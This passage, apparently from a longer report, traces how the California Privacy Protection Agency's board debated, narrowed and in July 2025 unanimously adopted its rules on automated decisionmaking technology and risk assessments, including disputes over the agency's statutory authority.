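Some people who might have benefited from the training opt-out had a low opinion of it. Karla Ortiz, an artist and a plaintiff in a class action against Stability AI, told the board in March that training datasets contained pictures of her face and nearly all her work. She called an opt-out "a ridiculous standard" because she might have to repeat it for every new model. Much of her complaint was about copyright, which the CCPA does not govern.

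Le accepted in March that there was a fair question about the spirit of Governor Newsom's executive order, which included promoting innovation. But in November he said that the order was about generative AI, that the rules were "not focused on generative AI", and that he did not know why people kept conflating the two. That was a fair description of the rules on opting out, but less accurate for risk assessments, because the March draft had required one before a business used personal information to train a large language model.

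### Publishing first and narrowing later

Much of the defense was about procedure. Le thought it was easier to publish a draft that might be too broad and cut it later than to expand a narrow one. Industry sends in most of the comments, so it would point out every excess, while the groups that might want to strengthen a narrow draft had fewer people to do the work. Expanding a draft would also raise the estimated cost of the rules, while cutting it would lower the estimate. He said he had been asking industry for better wording for three years and had rarely received any. Urban agreed that the board needed information more than time, and doubted that it would reach a "platonic ideal" alone.

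Worthe said that two experts on the board disagreed about whether the language worked, and he did not see how staff could respond to both. He was willing to risk two months of wasted paperwork to avoid another year of debate. De la Torre wanted five votes before the board went ahead, but Worthe said "the meaningful vote" was the vote to adopt, not a 3–2 vote at this stage. He would be concerned if the vote to adopt were not 5–0. He agreed with her that somebody would sue, but he thought this would happen "regardless of what the language says", so he saw no reason to wait.

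He was probably right about the lawsuit, but de la Torre was worried about losing it, and the wording would affect the outcome. The procedural argument is a good reason to invite comments, which can help an agency find a workable definition but cannot give it a power that the voters withheld.

The plan also had a practical flaw. The text hardly changed after March. Laird explained in November that the board had told staff to prepare the statement of reasons and an economic analysis for the March version, and Le said it "got frozen". Worthe himself asked why business groups should expect a better hearing in formal rulemaking, when they had raised the same concerns for over a year without result. Laird told him that the board could still make any change, including deleting the articles on risk assessments and ADMT, and that each round of changes would bring another 15 days of public comment.

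Drew Liebert, who had joined the board in March, had a different reason for going ahead. He had spent 20 years at the legislature, which considers thousands of bills a year, and he did not believe it could give these questions as much attention as the board was giving them. He reserved the right to vote no at the end. Even if he was right, an agency's careful work does not expand the authority the law gives it.

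### Those who thought the drafts too weak

Consumer Watchdog's *Are Draft AI Regs Too Strong or Too Weak?* noted that Mactaggart, who had led the campaign for Proposition 24, now said that some of the rules under it went too far. Unions and privacy groups mostly had the opposite complaint. In March they objected most to the "key factor" test, because a company could decide for itself that a tool didn't qualify. Le shared the concern and called the test a potential loophole. As a rule of thumb, he suggested treating a tool as a key factor if roughly four-fifths of a company's decisions agreed with its output.

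Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology explained the loophole most clearly, at the November meeting. A company that decides its tool is not important enough to be covered does not have to disclose it. Workers and regulators do not know the tool exists, so nobody can challenge the company's decision. Scherer cited ProPublica's reporting that the insurer Cigna had used an algorithm to reject in bulk claims that doctors were supposed to review. Bruno O'Neal of the California Nurses Association described a similar problem in hospitals, which often call their algorithms merely advisory. Many of the nurses the union surveyed risked discipline if they did not follow the algorithms' recommendations. O'Neal expected time pressure and fear of liability to influence the human reviewers in an appeal as well, which weakens Le's defense of the appeal exception.

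Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports welcomed the opt-out from behavioral advertising but thought the access right was too slow. She gave the example of a renter whom screening software confuses with someone who has a criminal record. The renter might wait 15 days for a notice and another 45 for an explanation before knowing enough to appeal. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wanted the agency to publish short versions of companies' risk assessments. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center objected to the new exceptions for employers, and several worker groups endorsed her concerns.

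None of these groups argued in March that the agency had the authority to do what they asked, although business groups argued at the same meeting that it did not. In November Gedye said that the rules were "well within the agency's authority" and cited section 1798.185, but she did not develop the point. She also cited a national poll in which most people were uncomfortable with algorithms making such decisions, which is evidence about policy rather than the statute's meaning. Carmen Comsti of the nurses' union said that protecting people from harmful ADMT was the agency's job "as authorized by statute". She then asked the agency to require testing and regulatory approval of any new technology before anyone could deploy it. Neither delegation authorizes anything close to a licensing system for technology, and the draft did not propose one.

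## The votes from March 2024 to July 2025, and how the rules were narrowed

On March 8, 2024, the board voted 5–0 to approve unrelated updates to existing rules. It then voted 3–2 to let staff prepare the papers for formal rulemaking on risk assessments and ADMT, with Urban, Le and Worthe in favor and Mactaggart and de la Torre against. The second vote had very little legal effect, since it bound no business and did not open a comment period.

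In practice it mattered more, because it settled which text the agency's economists would study. In the transcript of the November 2024 meeting that the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) published, Philip Laird, the general counsel, says that they probably spent eight months or more on their estimate, which went to the state's Department of Finance in August. If the board had then wanted to drop even one provision, such as the opt-out from behavioral advertising, staff would have had to revise the estimate and wait another 60 to 90 days for the department to review it. Once formal rulemaking had begun, the same cut would require only an update to a form of about five pages. The March vote therefore made the broad draft hard to change for the rest of the year. (Mactaggart, who had worked with economic models, doubted that deleting requirements from a finished one would take so long.)

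### No vote in July 2024

De la Torre soon left the board. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Audio Transcription of Recorded Public Meeting* (2024) lists Drew Liebert in her place on May 10.

The materials for the California Privacy Protection Agency's *July 16, 2024 Board Meeting* (2024) included possible action to advance the drafts to formal rulemaking. The law firm Alston & Bird (2024) reported that the board voted against advancing them, but Privacy World's *California Privacy Regs Advance But Vote on Drafts Delayed* (2024) and McDermott's *Draft CCPA Regulations Stalled as Agency Struggles With Applicability of ADMT Rules* (2024) both report that the board did not vote. The latter two are probably right, because staff had not finished the economic assessment, and Mactaggart said in November that he had opposed the drafts in July but mentioned only a March vote against them.

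According to Privacy World, the board asked staff to present the public with an alternative that might require businesses to assess the risks of all consequential decisions about people, not only those made with automated technology. Mactaggart favored a similar approach, which he called more protective of privacy. He said the agency "shouldn't care how a significant decision was arrived at". Under his approach, lenders would have needed an assessment whether or not they used a scoring program.

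### The 4–1 vote in November 2024

On November 8, 2024, the board voted 4–1 to advance the whole package to formal rulemaking and open a public comment period of at least 45 days. The motion, which Le made and Worthe seconded, also let staff make changes that reflected the day's discussion. Le, Liebert, Urban and Worthe voted yes, and Mactaggart voted no.

The package included rules on cybersecurity audits and insurance companies. Mactaggart thought the cybersecurity rules were in good shape. He wanted the board to approve the package without Articles 10 and 11, which covered risk assessments and automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT), and to bring those back in a smaller form.

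At least two of the four who outvoted him also wanted a narrower text. Le told him "I agree with a lot of your points" and hoped for a version "that isn't $3.5 billion", the agency's estimate of the cost to businesses. Le mentioned exempting low-risk activities and giving small businesses more time. Liebert said staff had heard "loud and clear" that the draft needed major changes. Urban was less definite, but she described the estimate as about the highest cost the board was likely to accept. Worthe asked for an answer to the business groups' question about authority over AI and checked that the board could still delete both articles later.

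The members disagreed mainly about whether to cut the draft before or after publishing it. Mactaggart had heard for a year that the board would fix the text at the next stage, and did not want to rely on that again.

Urban also mentioned the lawsuit over the agency's delay. IAPP (2024), the privacy professionals' association, identifies it as the one between the agency and the California Chamber of Commerce, one of the drafts' main critics. Mactaggart called the threat of such suits a "red herring" because, he argued, a much smaller set of rules would satisfy the mandate equally well.

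### Pressure in early 2025

The comment period opened on November 22, 2024. It was due to end on January 14, according to Hunton's *California Privacy Protection Agency Board Holds November Meeting, Advances New Regulations* (2024), but the agency kept it open until February 19. Laird told the board on April 4 that the agency had received 630 submissions (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025, April 4 transcript). About 430 appeared to come from a letter-writing campaign by consumers who supported the draft ADMT rules. About 165 came from industry and 13 from civil society groups. Le had predicted that industry would do most of the detailed work of criticizing a broad draft, and he appears to have been right.

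By then Brandie Nonnecke had replaced Le on the board. Le was still a member on January 27, but EPIC's *CCPA Open Letter* (2025), which a coalition sent in April, says he was "unceremoniously removed" that month. The coalition called him a champion of protections for consumers and workers. After he left, only two of the three members who had voted yes in March 2024 remained. But Le had already said he wanted to narrow the draft, so his departure does not by itself explain what the board did next.

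Eighteen legislators from both parties wrote to the board on February 19. In Members of the California Legislature's *Public Comment on ADMT Regulations* (2025), they argued that the agency has no authority "to regulate any AI (generative or otherwise)", because Proposition 24 does not mention AI. They also objected to Liebert's remark that the legislature could not give these questions enough attention. They asked the board to redraft all of its rules to lower their cost and to confine the ADMT rules to the subject named in section 1798.185.

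The legislators' claim about AI is too broad. A program that uses machine learning to reject job applicants is automated decisionmaking even if people also call it AI, and the voters told the agency to write rules on automated decisionmaking. The legislators had a better case against the provisions that named AI separately, such as the risk assessment for training a large language model. Their views on what voters meant in 2020 carry little weight in court, but a legislature can hinder an agency in other ways.

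According to the letter, the rules would cost $3.5 billion in the first year and $1 billion a year for the next ten, and 98,000 jobs would be lost at first. These figures came from the agency's own analysis, but they covered the whole package. In November, Mactaggart had estimated that the ADMT rules would cost $1.4 billion and said those rules and the risk assessments together might cost $2 billion or more. Staff argued that most of the cost would come early and that the rules would benefit the state in the long run.

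EPIC and its allies replied that the demand to start again showed a "fundamental misunderstanding" of the agency's authority. They added that many of the business groups telling the board to defer to the legislature were also opposing other efforts to regulate automated decisions.

At the April 4 meeting, staff asked the board for direction on six issues so that they could bring back a revised text in May. KQED's *Newsom Signals to California Privacy Watchdog That He's on Big Tech's Side* reports that Mactaggart now had a different concern about litigation. He feared that aggressive rules would lead industry to file lawsuits designed to overwhelm the agency's small staff with paperwork. This is a reason for caution even if the agency is right about the law, because defending lawsuits can leave a small agency with no time for enforcement.

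Governor Newsom wrote to the board later that month. In the letter, which KQED obtained, he said the rules could have "significant unintended consequences" and impose substantial costs. He said the agency could do what Proposition 24 required "without venturing into areas beyond its mandate", and that his office had been telling staff this for a year. In March 2024, staff had reported that the governor's office had no comments on the draft.

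Jake Snow, a lawyer at the ACLU of Northern California, told KQED that the agency had "really broad authority" and that the governor was repeating industry's arguments. Neither a governor's letter nor an executive order can change the statute. But the governor appoints two of the five board members, including the chair, and no court had yet ruled on the scope of the agency's mandate.

### What the board cut

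CalMatters reported that the board voted unanimously in May 2025 to weaken the draft. The public had until June 2 to comment on the revised text, according to Mondaq's *California Regulator Releases Updated Draft Regulations, Scales Back Proposed AI Privacy Rules* (2025). The table compares the text the board published in November 2024 with the final rules.

| Subject | November 2024 text | Final rules |
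|---|---|---|
| Definition of ADMT | Technology that makes a decision, replaces a human or is a key factor in a human's decision | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking |
| Artificial intelligence | A separate definition, used in the rules on risk assessments | No separate definition |
| Significant decisions | Finance, housing, insurance, education, criminal justice, employment, healthcare, and essential goods and services, including "access to" them | Providing or denying finance, housing, education, employment or healthcare |
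| Behavioral advertising | Opt-out and risk assessment, even for ads to a company's own customers | Neither, though selling or sharing personal information still requires an assessment |
| Profiling of workers and students | Opt-out, with exceptions, and risk assessment | Assessment for certain inferences; no opt-out unless there is a significant decision |
| Training | Opt-out and assessment if the technology is capable of a listed use | No opt-out; assessment if the business intends one of a shorter list of uses |
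| Risks that outweigh benefits | The business may not go ahead | Restricting or prohibiting the processing is the goal of the assessment |

The agency said it had narrowed the rules to simplify them and reduce costs for business, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency Goes DOGE on Data Regulations for AI and Algorithms*. Those reasons did not require the agency to concede that the earlier text was unlawful, and they left open how far the board's authority goes. Consumer Watchdog nevertheless traces the retreat to Mactaggart's complaint that the board was exceeding its authority under the statute.

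Board members had given various reasons for the main changes. Mactaggart objected to the definition of ADMT on grounds of both authority and workability, while Le mostly wanted to spare small businesses that used booking software. Mactaggart also objected that the definition of artificial intelligence covered "essentially all software", and gave the example of a store manager using a standard Excel function to choose opening hours. The legislators turned this complaint about breadth into one about the agency's authority.

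Le had policy reasons for giving behavioral advertising and training less priority. Mactaggart, who had once liked the advertising opt-out, said in November that the law was never meant to cover a company's ads to its own customers. He also feared that the draft would cover contextual ads, which are matched to the page someone is reading rather than to their history. He thought privacy law should encourage those ads.

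Some of the cuts removed provisions that would have been hard to defend in court. The training opt-out was hard to justify under a delegation covering businesses' "use" of ADMT. The final rules also omit the separate duty to test face and voice technology for accuracy and discrimination, which had the weakest statutory basis. On risk assessments, the agency returned to the statute's language about a "goal". A company no longer needs an assessment solely because it trains a chatbot on personal information.

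The dispute over authority explains the other cuts much less well. The ADMT delegation doesn't list fields, so it covers decisions about insurance as much as decisions about housing. The cuts to profiling may even make the rules too narrow. The delegation calls for opt-out rights for ADMT "including profiling", and Urban had argued that the draft used less power than the statute gave. Under the final rules, people can opt out only when a business uses ADMT for a significant decision, and a consumer group could argue that the voters required more.

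### The loan officer under the final rules

Mactaggart had asked in November to drop the opt-out whenever a person was "materially involved" in the decision. The final rules come close to this. Under them, a technology substantially replaces human decisionmaking if the business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

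A loan officer who spends a long time on an application and also reads a software score will usually meet all three conditions. The lender is then not using ADMT, even if the score was a key factor. It does not have to notify the applicant, explain the score or offer an opt-out, and the score does not by itself require a risk assessment. If the officer simply approves whatever the software recommends, the lender is using ADMT for a significant decision and has all of those duties, although it can still offer a human appeal instead of an opt-out. (The CCPA's exemptions for credit reports and financial data apply in either case.)

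This is much closer to Colorado's law than the March 2024 draft was, and Mactaggart clearly won the point. But the change does not solve the problem Matt Scherer raised about companies judging their own tools. A lender could previously decide that a score was not a key factor, and it can now decide that its officers really review the scores. The condition that reviewers have authority to change the decision may help in some cases. The nurses' union had described staff who risked discipline for departing from an algorithm's recommendation, and it is hard to say that such a nurse has that authority.

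### The 5–0 vote and its aftermath

On July 24, 2025, the board voted 5–0 to adopt the rules, with Liebert, Mactaggart, Nonnecke, Urban and Worthe all voting in favor (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). Unlike the earlier votes, this one completed the board's part in making the rules binding. Tom Kemp, who had become executive director that spring, told the members that California would "set the gold standard" even after the recent changes.

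By then, Mactaggart had got most of what he had asked for in November. Besides the change on human involvement, the board had removed "access to" from the definition of a significant decision and dropped the category of essential goods and services, which he had found unclear. But using ADMT for a significant decision still triggers a risk assessment, although he had wanted the agency to look at the activity and ignore the technology. The vote to adopt this much narrower text was unanimous, as Worthe had wanted.

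Privacy groups were unhappy with the result. EPIC (2025) had urged the board in May to resist pressure from industry, some legislators and the governor, and to restore the earlier text. Tech Policy Press' *Californians Deserve Better Than Newsom's DOGE But Better*, an essay that EPIC also published on its own site, blames the cuts on lobbying by the technology industry. It objects in particular that using ADMT for decisions about insurance, criminal justice or essential goods no longer triggers a risk assessment, although such decisions can do people serious harm. The agency's stated wish for simpler and cheaper rules does not really answer this strong objection to the policy.

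The Office of Administrative Law approved the rules in September 2025, and they took effect on January 1, 2026. The office has to check whether an agency has the authority to adopt a regulation, so the narrower text has passed one outside review that the broader text never went through.

By November 2026, Urban and Mactaggart were the only members left from the vote of March 2024. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Meeting Notice & Agenda* (2026) lists them with Liebert and two newer members, Jill Hamer and Nicole Ozer. For the closed session, it lists only unidentified litigation that the agency was trying to settle. In November 2024, by contrast, Urban had named the Chamber of Commerce's case before the board discussed it in private. The 2026 agenda names no lawsuit over the rules, let alone the wave of lawsuits that Mactaggart feared, but an agenda is weak evidence that nobody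 has sued.

Businesses that already use ADMT for significant decisions have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the rules on notice, opt-outs and access. They have until the end of 2027 to complete risk assessments for processing that began before 2026 and continues. The rules may change again before many businesses have much experience with them, because the November 2026 agenda included possible amendments to the sections on ADMT opt-outs and access requests.
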